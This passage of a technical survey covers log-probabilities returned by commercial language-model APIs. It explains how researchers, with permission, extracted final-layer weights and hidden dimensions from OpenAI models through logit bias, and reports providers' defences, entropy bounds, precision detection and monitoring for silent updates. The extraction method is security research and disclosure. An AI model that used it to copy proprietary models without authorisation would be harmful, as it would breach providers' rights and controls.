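With OpenAI's permission, the team tested five of its models. For under $20, they copied the final matrices of Ada and Babbage, two small models from the GPT-3 family, and found hidden dimensions of 1,024 and 2,048. After they allowed for the unknown transformation, the copied weights differed from the real ones by less than 0.0007 on average. By comparison, random weights differed from the real ones by about 0.02 in the team's tests on open models.

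For GPT-3.5-turbo, the researchers recovered only the hidden dimension, for under $200. They estimated that copying the full matrix would cost under $2,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct and about $8,000 for the chat model, gpt-3.5-turbo-1106. OpenAI confirmed that the dimensions were right. The researchers agreed not to publish the GPT-3.5 dimensions and deleted the data.

The team did not steal a working model. The final matrix cannot produce text without the layers that compute the hidden vector, and those stayed secret. In a blog post about the work, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), the team considered a direct extension of the attack to the whole model unlikely. The rank argument works because the last step is linear. A single nonlinear step is enough to break it, and the earlier layers contain many. The team did not run the attack on GPT-4 or Google's PaLM-2,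 although both were vulnerable, because they had permission only for the five OpenAI models.

The hidden dimension is useful to a competitor mainly as a clue to the number of parameters. Carlini and colleagues considered the attack more important as a precedent, because researchers had mostly assumed that nobody could extract exact weights from a commercial language model. They also worried that others might extend the attack in unforeseen ways.

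### An independent estimate, and an argument for openness

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) published the second paper to use the rank argument, *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, the same month. They collected nearly 6,000 full distributions from gpt-3.5-turbo between 1 and 19 February for less than $1,000. They had no agreement to withhold the result. The singular values dropped between positions 4,600 and 4,650, which gives an upper estimate of the hidden dimension.

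The researchers guessed that GPT-3.5-turbo's true hidden dimension was 4,096, because hidden dimensions are often powers of two. Corrupted outputs can only raise the measured count, so about 500 of them would explain why it was higher. Open models with this hidden dimension usually have around 7 billion parameters, but GPT-3.5-turbo could have many more if it is a mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token.

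The measured range is much better supported than the guess that the hidden dimension is 4,096. LLaMA models have hidden dimensions of 4,096, 5,120, 6,656 and 8,192, and only the first and last are powers of two. The other two are multiples of 512, as is 4,608, which lies inside the measured range and so fits without assuming that any data was corrupted. OpenAI has confirmed the team's figures for two other versions of GPT-3.5-turbo only in private, so the 4,096 figure remains unverified.

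Finlayson and colleagues thought customers had more to gain from this kind of access than providers had to lose. The set of all outputs a model can produce, which they call its image, depends on W and works as a signature. They tested this on Pythia-70m, a small open model whose developers published many snapshots from its training. An output from one snapshot fitted only that snapshot's image, and not even those of the snapshots just before and after.

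A customer who records a model's image and its responses to a few fixed prompts could therefore tell whether the provider has changed the model without announcing it, and roughly how:

| What the customer observes | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Same logits, same image | No update |
| New logits, same image | A new hidden prompt, or further training that left W alone |
| New logits, image changed by a simple low-rank term | A LoRA update, a cheap form of fine-tuning that adds a small correction to the weights |
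| New logits, new image | Retraining of the whole model |

The same test could expose a company that sells access to someone else's open model in breach of the model's licence. Finlayson and colleagues acknowledge some of the test's limits. A dishonest provider could avoid a match by training the model slightly further, and nobody had yet written an efficient test for LoRA updates. OpenAI's API also returned slightly different values when the researchers repeated a request, perhaps because different machines handled it, so a customer would have to distinguish this variation from a real update.

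Silent updates also matter for work on uncertainty, because researchers need repeatable measurements from a model that stays the same. A calibration curve from January is little use for judging a model that the provider replaced in February under the same name. Finlayson and colleagues concluded that providers did not need to change their APIs in response to their results. They argued that knowing the hidden dimension does not help a competitor improve its own model, and that full outputs only make known threats, such as prompt inversion and training an imitation of the model, more efficient.

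### Disclosure and the changes of March 2024

According to the blog post by Carlini's team, its members had known about the mathematical idea since 2020 but realised only in October 2023 that it would work on commercial APIs. They had a working attack in November, and in December they told the affected companies and several others whose services might be vulnerable to variants. Google introduced changes after the usual 90-day disclosure period, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024, blocking the team's method before its paper appeared.

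Both companies restricted the use of log-probabilities together with logit bias. At OpenAI, the bias still affected which token the model chose, but the API now returned the log-probabilities from before the bias was applied. A customer could still force the model to answer "B", but the returned values would show how likely "B" had been without the bias. Anthropic's API had never offered logit bias, so the attack did not work there.

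OpenAI emailed some customers about the change but does not seem to have announced it generally, and others discovered it when their programs stopped working. In *Logit_bias does not work now*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reports that the same code had worked a month earlier and dates the change to 3 March. Another thread, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, dates it to 4 March and adds that the API now returned up to 20 log-probabilities per position instead of five, which benefited customers who only wanted the most likely tokens.

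The change made the attack more expensive but still possible. Carlini and colleagues also developed attacks that use logit bias and the model's text but no log-probabilities. The best of these took about 15 times as many requests per logit as their best attack with log-probabilities. Finlayson and colleagues also point out that once someone has paid to compute a model's image, they can publish it, and others can then recover full distributions with far fewer requests.

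### What each defence costs honest users

The papers discuss several other defences. Some hide the weights and the hidden dimension, and others are meant to protect the prompt.

| Defence | Effect on the attacks | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|
| Return log-probabilities from before the bias (OpenAI's choice) | Extraction costs much more | No values for chosen tokens outside the top 20 |
| Remove log-probabilities, keep logit bias | Extraction costs much more | No perplexity, P(True) or other score from token probabilities |
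| Remove logit bias, keep log-probabilities | Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover full distributions | No way to ban words or restrict answers to a set of labels |
| Add noise to the logits | The copy of W becomes less accurate as noise grows | Every score becomes less accurate too |
| Enlarge W after training | The rank suggests too large a hidden dimension | Probably little |
| Use a model design without the narrow hidden vector | Outputs no longer reveal an image | The provider must train a new model |
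| Return only text, at temperature 0 | Meant to protect prompts | No token probabilities and no varied samples |

Removing logit bias would do the least harm to uncertainty measurement, because none of the standard scores requires it. It would have protected the models better than OpenAI's choice did, and customers could have kept the log-probabilities. But many customers use logit bias to control the model's output, and Finlayson and colleagues warn that an API without it could be much less useful. OpenAI kept both features and removed only the connection between them.

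Random variation in OpenAI's responses did not stop Finlayson and colleagues from collecting full distributions, though they estimated that it made them about five times as expensive to collect. Because averaging can remove random noise, Carlini and colleagues studied noise that stays the same when a user repeats a prompt. They also checked whether quantisation, which stores a model's weights in fewer bits to save memory, happens to add enough noise to protect a model. It did not, as they found the hidden dimension of a LLaMA model with the same number of requests at 16, 8 and 4 bits.

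*Language Model Inversion* makes the most drastic proposal, calling text-only output at temperature 0 the only foolproof way to protect a prompt. This works only if the provider also removes logit bias, which the same paper uses to recover probabilities from exactly this kind of output. This restriction would also be the worst outcome for anyone who measures uncertainty. Even SelfCheckGPT would have little to compare, because a model at temperature 0 gives nearly the same answer every time.

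### The uncertainty measures that stopped working

Users could still compute perplexity, sequence log-probability and semantic entropy after the March change, because these measures need only the log-probabilities of the tokens the model generates. The change affected users who wanted the probability of particular answers, including those the model was unlikely to give.

One developer used GPT-4 to answer multiple-choice questions and added a bias of 100 to the letters A to E. Until March, the five log-probabilities the API returned were always for these letters, so they showed how the model divided its probability among the options. Afterwards, the list contained "B" at 99.99%, followed by "The", "Option", and two variants of "B" with a space or a quotation mark in front, but no values for A, C, D or E.

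Little was lost in this case. The last log-probability on the list was −17.58, so each missing letter had a probability below about two in a hundred million. A user can also work around the change when all the options are on the list. If "A" has a probability of 0.06 and "B" has 0.02 because the model is more likely to begin with "The", dividing each by their sum gives 0.75 and 0.25. Adding a large equal bias to both would have produced the same figures.

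The main loss occurs when the options being compared fall outside the top 20 tokens, which is more likely when there are many labels or the model tends to begin its answer with a phrase. The user then knows only that each missing option is less likely than the last token on the list, not which of two missing options is more likely. The theory-of-mind researchers who compared "true" with "false" by biasing both would face this problem whenever one of the words was not listed. Users also can no longer assemble the full distribution from log-probabilities to compute the exact entropy of a token.

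Customers continued to ask for the missing values. In *Logprobs for specific tokens, not just top tokens*, a developer sorting headlines with GPT-4o-mini wanted the log-probabilities of labels such as "Art" and "Sports", even when they were not among the most likely tokens. Another user replied that, as far as they understood, OpenAI was deliberately preventing this to keep its models from being stolen. In *We need a logit_bias parameter*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a customer asked for logit bias, which the Gemini API then lacked. The person who replied promised to pass the request to the product team but did not say why the setting was missing.

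## From 2024: computing uncertainty from twenty log-probabilities

After March 2024, customers of OpenAI's chat API could see at most the 20 most likely tokens at each position, with log-probabilities calculated before any logit bias was applied. A model's full vocabulary may have 200,000 tokens. The limit usually doesn't affect perplexity, but it makes entropy estimates too low and makes it impossible to compare two labels when both are missing from the list.

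### What the list leaves intact

The model computes its softmax over the whole vocabulary before the API shortens the list, so a listed token has the same log-probability as in the full distribution. Perplexity and sequence log-probability have no truncation error as long as every sampled token is on the list.

A user can also calculate the unseen mass, r, which is the total probability of the unlisted tokens, by subtracting the sum of the listed probabilities from 1. *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (2026), a paper on copying models through such APIs, adds that no unseen token can be more likely than the last token on the list, whose probability is p_k.

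The unseen mass is usually small. *HALT* (Shapiro, Taneja and Goel, 2026) tested 12 models and found that the top 20 tokens hold between 95% and 99.7% of the probability, depending on the model. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (Moslonka, Garnier and Randrianarivo, 2025) found a median unseen mass below 0.01% with only ten tokens listed, using 180,000 tokens from the open model Mistral-Small. The two results are compatible if the unseen mass is tiny at most positions and large at a few. *What Your LLM API Isn't Telling You About Token Probabilities* (Sneiderman, 2026) reports that in open-ended text the top 20 miss more than 1% of the probability at about one position in five, but this test is self-published and covers only 140 completions.

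These calculations assume that the API returns true log-probabilities. Sneiderman warns that some services return raw logits instead. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026), a study of how to protect exercises against AI cheating, mentions that an API might also rescale the listed probabilities to add up to 1. Users can check for both. A positive value cannot be a log-probability, and if the listed probabilities add up to exactly 1 at every position of a long text, they have probably been rescaled.

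### One missing value in a long answer

When the sampled token is not among the top 20, OpenAI returns -9999.0 in place of its log-probability. Take an answer of 100 tokens in which 99 have an average log-probability of -0.2. The last token is missing from its list, where r is 0.03 and p_k is 0.001. The result depends on what the user does with the missing value:

| Treatment of the missing token | Average log-probability | Perplexity |
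|---|---|---|
| Keep -9999.0 | -100.19 | about 3 × 10⁴³ |
| Leave the token out | -0.200 | 1.22 |
| Use the lowest listed value, ln 0.001 = -6.91 | -0.267 | 1.31 |
| Divide r evenly among all unseen tokens, giving -15.71 | -0.355 | 1.43 |

Leaving the token out removes the most surprising part of the answer, so the model looks more confident than it was. Using the lowest listed value is better, and *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) fills similar gaps this way. That value is the highest the token could have had, so the true perplexity is at least 1.31. If r is smaller than p_k, ln r is a tighter limit. The even division is only a guess, because the token could be more or less likely than the average unseen one. A careful user would report the lower limit and the number of missing tokens.

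Missing values are common in long answers. At a temperature of 1, the chance of sampling an unlisted token is r. If r were 0.3% at every position, a 500-token answer would have a 78% chance of containing at least one unlisted token. If r were 5%, the answer would contain about 25 of them. Greedy decoding avoids the problem because the most likely token is always listed, but it changes the text that the user is scoring.

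### Bounds on the entropy of a token

The entropy of the next token has a part from the listed tokens, which the user can calculate exactly, and a part from the unseen tail:

H_tail = −Σ p ln p, summing over the unseen tokens

Each unseen probability is at most p_k, and also at most r, since r is the total. Each −ln p is therefore at least as large as both −ln p_k and −ln r. Weighting by p and adding up gives a lower bound:

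H_tail ≥ r × max(−ln p_k, −ln r)

The upper bound comes from the fact that entropy is highest when the probability is spread evenly, which *Distribution Prompting* (2025) derives in an appendix. With V tokens in the vocabulary and k on the list, each unseen token then has probability r/(V − k), so

H_tail ≤ r ln((V − k)/r)

For k = 20, r = 0.03, p_k = 0.001 and V = 200,000, the tail adds between 0.21 and 0.47 nats. It adds 0.21 nats if thirty unseen tokens each have a probability of 0.001, and 0.47 nats if the probability is spread evenly over all 199,980 unseen tokens.

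Published methods mostly use a shortcut that gives a single number. Moslonka and colleagues ignore the tail. Shapiro and colleagues rescale the 20 probabilities so that they add up to 1. *Entropy Heat-Mapping* (2025), which looks for errors in text that GPT-4o has transcribed from images, treats the tail as one extra token, as do Toney-Wails and Wails (2025), in *Certain but not Probable*. To compare the shortcuts, suppose the list has one token at 0.9, one at 0.052 and 18 at 0.001:

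| Method | Entropy in nats |
|---|---|
| Rescale the 20 listed tokens | 0.354 |
| Ignore the tail | 0.373 |
| Treat the tail as one "other" token | 0.478 |
| Bounds | 0.580 to 0.844 |

All three shortcuts give less than the lowest possible value. The "other" token adds only −r ln r, or 0.105 nats, about half the minimum, because it combines at least 30 tokens into a single outcome. *Entropy Heat-Mapping* acknowledges its figure is a lower bound and calls the gap negligible in practice.

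Moslonka and colleagues also calculate an upper bound, but for a sampler that considers only the 50 most likely tokens. With this cutoff, the example has 30 unseen tokens, which can add at most 0.21 nats, so the upper and lower bounds coincide. A customer of a closed model may not know whether such a cutoff applies.

The bounds are tight at most positions. When r is 0.01%, for example, the tail adds at most 0.002 nats. The bounds are wide where the model spreads its probability over many tokens, which are often the positions that matter most to someone looking for uncertainty.

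### Whether the tail matters for finding errors

Entropy estimates that are too low can still rank answers correctly. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026), a paper on training methods, reports a correlation of 0.999 between entropy computed from the top 20 tokens and exact entropy. The correlation would be just as high if every estimate were 10% too low, so it supports using the estimates to rank answers but not to measure uncertainty in absolute terms.

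Shapiro and colleagues tested how many tokens a detector of hallucinations needs. They count false claims, unsupported claims and faulty inferences as hallucinations. They trained a small network to detect whether an answer contains one from its sequence of log-probabilities. The F1 score in the table combines precision and recall and ranges from 0 to 1.

| Listed tokens | Probability covered, across 12 models | Overall F1 with Llama 3.1 8B |
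|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57–65% | 0.593 |
| 5 | 88–98% | 0.635 |
| 10 | 93–99% | 0.658 |
| 15 | 94–99% | 0.661 |
| 20 | 95–99.7% | 0.670 |

Most of the benefit came from the first ten tokens. The order of the values mattered more than their number. Detectors that used only averages and similar summaries of the same log-probabilities over the whole answer reached at most 0.430. A burst of uncertainty in one place seems to be a better sign of an error than a slightly raised average.

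Moslonka and colleagues also found that performance levelled off at around eight to ten tokens. Their basic score is the average top-k entropy over an answer. On trivia questions, it reached an AUROC of 0.746 to 0.814 across four open models, and a version with trained weights for each rank reached 0.820 to 0.858. SelfCheckGPT, with ten extra samples per question, reached 0.701 to 0.811. The comparison is somewhat unfair to sampling, because it used a version of SelfCheckGPT that measures sentence similarity instead of the chat-model judge that did best in the original tests. On a second set of questions, the trained version's AUROC fell to 0.648 to 0.732. Neither study tested a closed model.

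For multiple-choice questions, Sneiderman found the same calibration error with five listed tokens as with about 99,000. In longer answers, the choice of formula for combining token probabilities shifted calibration error by 0.15 to 0.29, depending on the model. For example, a three-token answer with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has a confidence of 0.36 as a product, 0.50 as the lowest value, 0.71 as a geometric mean, 0.73 as an ordinary mean and 0.90 if only the first token counts.

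### Missing and divided labels

P(True) requires the probability of one particular answer, but the vocabulary may contain "True", "true" and "True" with a space in front as separate tokens. *Fighting Fire with Fire* adds up the probabilities of all the accepted forms. Here ℓₜ is the log-probability of form t of answer a:

p(a) = Σₜ exp(ℓₜ)

If the three forms have probabilities of 0.62, 0.05 and 0.01, the total is 0.68, and counting only the first form would understate it. A fourth form, such as "TRUE", may be missing from the list. If the last listed token has a probability of 0.0001, the missing form can add at most 0.0001. In general, m missing forms add at most the smaller of m × p_k and r.

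The same limit applies when a whole label is missing. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) asked models for ratings on a scale with six possible digits, and some digits were missing from OpenAI's lists. The researchers first gave each missing digit the lowest listed log-probability, then recalculated with a probability of practically zero. The study's two indices changed by less than 0.0037 and 0.000031 for GPT-4.1 Nano, the most affected model.

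The limit is much less helpful when every label is unlikely. Suppose "Sports" has a probability of 0.002, "Art" is missing, and p_k is 0.001. "Sports" could have anywhere from 67% to 100% of the two labels' combined probability. Since logit bias no longer brings labels onto the list, the user has to write a prompt that makes the model begin its answer with the label.

Labels that span several tokens cause a different problem, because the API shows alternatives only along the sequence the model generated. With 20 alternatives at each of three positions, there are already 8,000 possible sequences. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025), a guide to collecting word ratings from models, recommends averaging the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities. It restricts this method to whole numbers from 0 to 999 because a number with decimals usually takes several tokens.

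### Coins, dice and the "other" token

In November 2025, Toney-Wails and Wails published a test of whether token probabilities match known chances. They gave GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat ten prompts, such as "Flip a coin" and "Pick a Shakespeare play", and told the models to respond only with the result. Each model answered every prompt five times as written and five times with added words such as "fair" or "uniformly at random". The researchers then compared the tokens' average probability and entropy with those of a truly random choice.

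All the answers were valid but far from random. Both models answered "heads" on all ten coin flips and "4" on all ten rolls of a die. GPT-4.1 gave "heads" a probability of 0.999 even when the prompt specified a fair coin, though both models could explain the correct probabilities in separate conversations. The 0.999 is therefore a good estimate of how likely GPT-4.1 is to write "heads", but not of how likely the coin is to land heads.

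The table gives entropies in bits, as the paper does (one bit is 0.69 nats). The third column shows the calculated entropy that a perfectly random model would score under the paper's method if every outcome began with its own token. In the last two columns, the first figure is for the plain prompt and the second is for the prompt that asked for a fair or random choice.

| Prompt | True entropy | Perfectly random model, scored with an "other" token | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-Chat |
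|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | 1 | 1 | 0.0002 / 0.0083 | 0.00011 / 0.02 |
| Die | 2.58 | 2.58 | 0.279 / 0.447 | 1.24 / 1.16 |
| Rock, paper, scissors | 1.59 | 1.59 | 1.29 / 0.66 | 0.5 / 0.15 |
| Shakespeare play | 5.29 | 3.22 | 0.89 / 2.98 | 0.144 / 1.1 |
| Country hit by a dart | 7.96 | 0.75 | 3.47 / 3.0 | 0.987 / 1.0 |

The results for the coin, the die and rock, paper, scissors are sound, because all the outcomes fit on a list of 20. With 248 countries, a model that chose uniformly at random would have most of its probability assigned to the single "other" token, so its measured entropy would be lower than GPT-4.1's. Toney-Wails and Wails say that their entropies are probably slight underestimates, but for prompts with many outcomes the error can be larger than the effect they wanted to measure. Token probabilities are better evidence for those prompts. When asked to pick a play uniformly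 at random, GPT-4.1 gave its choice an average probability of 0.2, about eight times the correct 0.026.

DeepSeek's die rolls also suggest that the service may sample from a different distribution than the one it returns. On the plain prompt, the model answered "4" all five times, although the token's average probability was only about 0.3. At that probability, five independent draws would all give "4" less than 1% of the time.

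### Temperature and repeated requests

According to Moslonka and colleagues, OpenAI's API, like vLLM, computes log-probabilities from the raw logits regardless of the temperature the user sets. OpenAI does not mention this in its description of the setting, but a user can check it by sending the same one-token request at two temperatures. If they are right, entropies from requests at different temperatures are comparable.

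Users can convert the ratio between two listed tokens to another temperature T:

pᵢ(T) / pⱼ(T) = (pᵢ / pⱼ)^(1/T)

Token probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 have a ratio of 4. At a temperature of 0.5 the ratio is 16, so the model would choose the first token about 94% of the time. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* used one set of returned values to calculate results for temperatures from 0.3 to 1.3 in this way.

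Setting the temperature to 0 does not make log-probabilities repeatable. Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" over two weeks in August 2025 and found that the log-probability of each token fluctuated around an average. Computers round after each step of a calculation, so the order of the steps can change the result. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total then rounds to 101. In a language model, the order depends on the hardware and on how many other requests the server is processing at the same time. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, notes that the differences are sometimes large enough to change which of two nearly tied words ranks first. The rest of the answer can then differ too.

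OpenAI used to offer a "seed" setting meant to make sampling repeatable, and each response included a fingerprint of the system that produced it. OpenAI now lists both as deprecated.

Averaging over repeated requests reduces the noise. *Fighting Fire with Fire* gives a lower limit for the true average that holds whatever form the variation takes, provided the calls are independent and the model does not change. For K calls and an accepted risk of error η, the limit is the observed average minus √(ln(1/η)/(2K)). With 30 calls and a 5% risk, this subtracts 0.22, so an observed average of 0.90 gives a lower limit of only 0.68. The real variation is probably far smaller, but proving that requires many calls or further assumptions. The study's detector counts 30 returned answers instead of using log-probabilities, so that the same procedure works with every provider.

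### Rounding reveals a model's number format

Log-probabilities can also contain rounding errors from the format used to store a model's logits. A common 16-bit format, BF16, can represent numbers near 1 only in steps of about 0.0078. The step size doubles each time the numbers double, so it is 0.125 for logits between 16 and 32. Two tokens with logits in that range have either equal probabilities or probabilities that differ by at least 13%, however many decimals the API prints.

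Zhang, Rando and colleagues, in *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, a paper for the ICLR conference in 2026, showed that outsiders can detect these steps. Subtracting the constant that turns a position's logits into log-probabilities hides the steps, and adding it back makes them visible again. In an example from *precision extraction*, the researchers' blog post on the method, the constant is 3.137399:

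| Token | Returned log-probability | After adding the constant |
|---|---|---|
| Line break | -1.012399 | 2.125 |
| " I" | -2.371774 | 0.765625 |
| " You" | -3.793649 | -0.65625 |
| " It" | -4.059275 | -0.921875 |

The numbers on the right are all values that BF16 can represent. An outsider does not know the constant, but the format has only 65,536 values, and the first logit must be one of them. The method tries each value, works out the constant it implies, and checks whether that constant also turns the other 19 log-probabilities into permitted values. It allows a small tolerance because the subtraction involves rounding. The search starts with the coarsest format and takes milliseconds. If no format fits, the method reports FP32, the ordinary 32-bit format.

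The researchers first tested the method on a small open model after rounding its logits to known formats. Its only notable errors were between two 8-bit formats, which it confused in 11% of cases. They then sent 100 simple prompts to each of ten commercial models. The method classified GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4-turbo and two Gemini 2.0 Flash models as FP32 every time. It classified GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their smaller versions as BF16 on 97% to 100% of prompts.

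The BF16 results are stronger evidence than the FP32 results. Twenty values would almost never all fit BF16's coarse grid by chance, but the method reports FP32 whenever no other format fits. A provider that scales its logits in 32-bit arithmetic before the softmax would therefore be reported as FP32, as would one that uses an unusual format. The findings also apply only to the logits, and the rest of the model may use other formats.

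OpenAI's 2024 restriction, a response to the rank attack, did not stop this method, which needs no logit bias and usually only one request. The top 20 values therefore still revealed the format, which OpenAI had not published. Zhang and colleagues consider the leak minor, since a competitor gains little from knowing the format. They say that adding random noise to the returned values would stop it completely. Noise of about 0.01 would change each probability by only 1%, which would hardly affect most uncertainty scores.

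### Detecting silent changes to a model

Researchers had proposed in 2024 to detect unannounced updates from a model's full output distributions, which the March restrictions made expensive to collect. Chauvin and colleagues found a way to do it with the few log-probabilities that remained. They send the letter "x", request one token of output, and repeat this several times. Later they do the same again. For each token i on the lists they compute the average log-probability in the first period, aᵢ, and in the second, bᵢ. The difference between the periods is

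S = (1/n) Σᵢ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

where n is the number of different tokens. If two tokens move from -0.10 and -2.50 to -0.14 and -2.20, S is 0.17. To find out whether ordinary variation could explain this, the method shuffles the responses between the two periods many times and counts how often S comes out at least as large.

The researchers tested this on 290 altered versions of five open models, some with as little as one step of extra training. They compared it with a method that looks for differences in the generated text and with one that repeats 100 algebra questions.

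| Method | AUROC for telling altered from original models | Cost of hourly checks for a year, at GPT-4.1 prices |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Generated text | 0.670 | $146 |

The margins of error for the first two overlap, so the clearest overall advantage is the lower cost. Log-probabilities were also much more sensitive to very small changes. They reliably revealed the removal of about 0.1% of a model's weights, while the algebra questions required the removal of about 6% and the text comparison required the removal of half.

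Chauvin and colleagues then checked 189 commercial endpoints (each one model served by one provider) every hour for more than four months in 2025. They found 37 suspected changes at seven of the ten providers. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which customers might expect to stay the same because anyone can download the weights. Two were on Microsoft's Azure service, and one affected xAI's Grok 4. The researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply, and the other two declined to give details, though one said it made changes regularly.

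The monitoring detected no changes at the 19 OpenAI endpoints, but OpenAI may still have made some. To avoid false alarms, the monitoring counted a change only if S exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average, so it would miss many small updates. The method also cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware or software.

Providers can also make such monitoring harder. On 24 September 2025, requests to GPT-4.1 through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, began to fail unless they allowed at least 16 tokens of output. OpenAI's own API still accepted lower limits. When a provider returns no log-probabilities, outsiders have to rely on the text. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) develops a test for that case that aims to use few requests.

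## From September 2024: reasoning models that hide their reasoning

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, two models trained to reason at length before they answer. Willison (2024) reported the same day, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, that the models generate reasoning tokens before the visible answer, and that OpenAI bills customers for these tokens but does not show them. OpenAI suggested allowing for about 25,000 reasoning tokens on prompts that benefit from reasoning.

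The new models did not return log-probabilities either, even for the visible answer. A third-party copy of OpenAI's guide to o1-preview, *Reasoning models*, lists log-probabilities as unsupported during the beta phase. The restriction remained after the beta. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *OpenAI o1 streaming now available + API access for tiers 1–5*, a user lists them among the settings that o1 rejects. In another thread, *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a developer who had used log-probabilities to judge answers based on retrieved documents reports losing them after moving from GPT-4o to gpt-5-mini. Another user replied that no reasoning model had returned them since o1-preview. OpenAI later allowed them on some models with reasoning switched off.

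### OpenAI's reasons for hiding the reasoning

OpenAI's launch announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), gives several reasons for hiding the reasoning. The company hoped to monitor the reasoning, for example to check whether a model was manipulating a user. It argued that this would work only if the model could express its thoughts freely, so OpenAI could not train the reasoning to follow company policy or suit users' preferences. It did not want to show users reasoning that lacked this training. The announcement also mentions user experience and "competitive advantage", which Willison took to mean that OpenAI didn't want other companies to train their models on the reasoning. He called the decision a big step backwards for developers who need to know how a model arrived at its output.

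OpenAI acknowledged that hiding the reasoning had disadvantages. To offset some of them, it trained the model to repeat useful ideas from the reasoning in its answer and showed a model-written summary of the reasoning.

These reasons also explain why OpenAI would withhold log-probabilities for the reasoning tokens, since a list of the likely tokens at each position would largely reveal the text. They do not explain why it also withheld them for the visible answer, and the announcement does not discuss that decision. OpenAI may have done so because the answer's probabilities depend on the reasoning and might reveal some of it, just as they can reveal hidden prompts. However, 20 values per position would reveal much less than a full distribution.

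### What the answer's log-probability leaves out

Suppose OpenAI had returned log-probabilities for o1's visible answers. They would still not have measured the same thing as in earlier models. Let x be the prompt, z the reasoning and y the answer. The probability that the model gives the answer y is

p(y | x) = Σ p(z | x) p(y | x, z), summing over every reasoning text z

A chat model that answers immediately has no reasoning z, so the API can directly return p(y | x), the probability of answer y given prompt x. A reasoning model samples one z before it answers, so the log-probability of its answer gives only p(y | x, z), the probability of the answer after that particular reasoning.

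Take a question with two possible answers, A and B. In seven of ten runs the reasoning leads to A, and in three it leads to B. Each run gives its own answer a probability of 0.99 and the other answer 0.01. The average for A is

p(A | x) ≈ 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.696

A customer who sends one request would see a probability of 0.99 for whichever answer came back. In three requests out of ten, the customer would see 0.99 for B, although the model's overall probability of answering B is about 0.30.

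Different runs of o1 sometimes gave different answers to the same problem. OpenAI reports that o1 solved 74% of the problems on a 2024 mathematics exam with one attempt each, and 83% when it took the most common of 64 answers. Taking the most common answer could not have raised the score if every run on a problem had given the same one.

A customer with access to answer log-probabilities could estimate the sum by repeating the request and averaging the probabilities. They would have to convert each log-probability to a probability before averaging, because averaging the ten log-probabilities for A and then converting gives 0.25. But after paying for ten runs, the customer could also count the answers and get 0.70. The standard error, the typical size of the sampling error, would be 0.145 for the count and 0.142 for the average of probabilities. Nearly all the variation comes from the reasoning,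 so only more runs would reduce the error much.

Answer log-probabilities would be more useful if the model were still undecided after reasoning. If it gave A a probability of 0.6 in every run, the log-probabilities from one run would show this, whereas counting the answers from ten runs would give only a rough estimate. Reasoning seems to make such indecision less common. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) tracked the probability of the final answer in models that answer questions about images. As the reasoning increasingly implied an answer, that answer's probability rose, whether or not it was correct. Accuracy usually improved, but perplexity and other scores based on the answer's tokens tended to become worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

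*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) found a similar loss in ranking when it compared pairs of ordinary and reasoning models of the same design and size. With reasoning, precision rose by 78.2% and calibration error fell by 60.8%, but AUROC fell by 23.3%. Calibration improved because precision was higher, and reasoning had no significant separate effect on it. When a model is right more often, its high probabilities match its accuracy better, even if they are less useful for identifying the remaining errors.

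### Confidence inside the reasoning

Researchers who run open-weight models can read the log-probabilities of the reasoning as well. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, used them to decide which of many attempts at a problem to trust. Their method, DeepConf, starts with a confidence value for each position, computed from the k most likely tokens:

C = −(1/k) Σ ln pⱼ, summing over the k tokens

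When the model gives one token almost all the probability, the others have very negative log-probabilities, so C is high. For the restaurant label, with log-probabilities of -0.0214, -4.8219 and -5.6293, C is 3.49. If the three labels were equally likely, it would be 1.10. C does not depend on which token the model chose.

DeepConf averages C over a sliding window, typically of 2,048 tokens, because an average over the whole run can hide a short stretch of low confidence. It then scores the run by its lowest window, by the average of its lowest 10% of windows, or by its last 2,048 tokens. Runs with higher scores get more weight in a vote on the answer, and the method can discard lower-scoring runs before the vote.

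Fu and colleagues generated 4,096 runs per problem and repeatedly drew 512 of them. The table gives accuracy in percent on two mathematics competitions. The last column shows the accuracy when only the 10% of runs with the highest confidence in their last 2,048 tokens vote.

| Model and competition | One run | Majority of 512 | Most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2025 | 76.9 | 82.3 | 87.4 |
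| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 58.1 | 69.6 | 83.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2025 | 71.7 | 80.1 | 80.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, HMMT 2025 | 51.9 | 63.3 | 62.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 91.8 | 97.0 | 99.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 78.9 | 92.9 | 88.9 |

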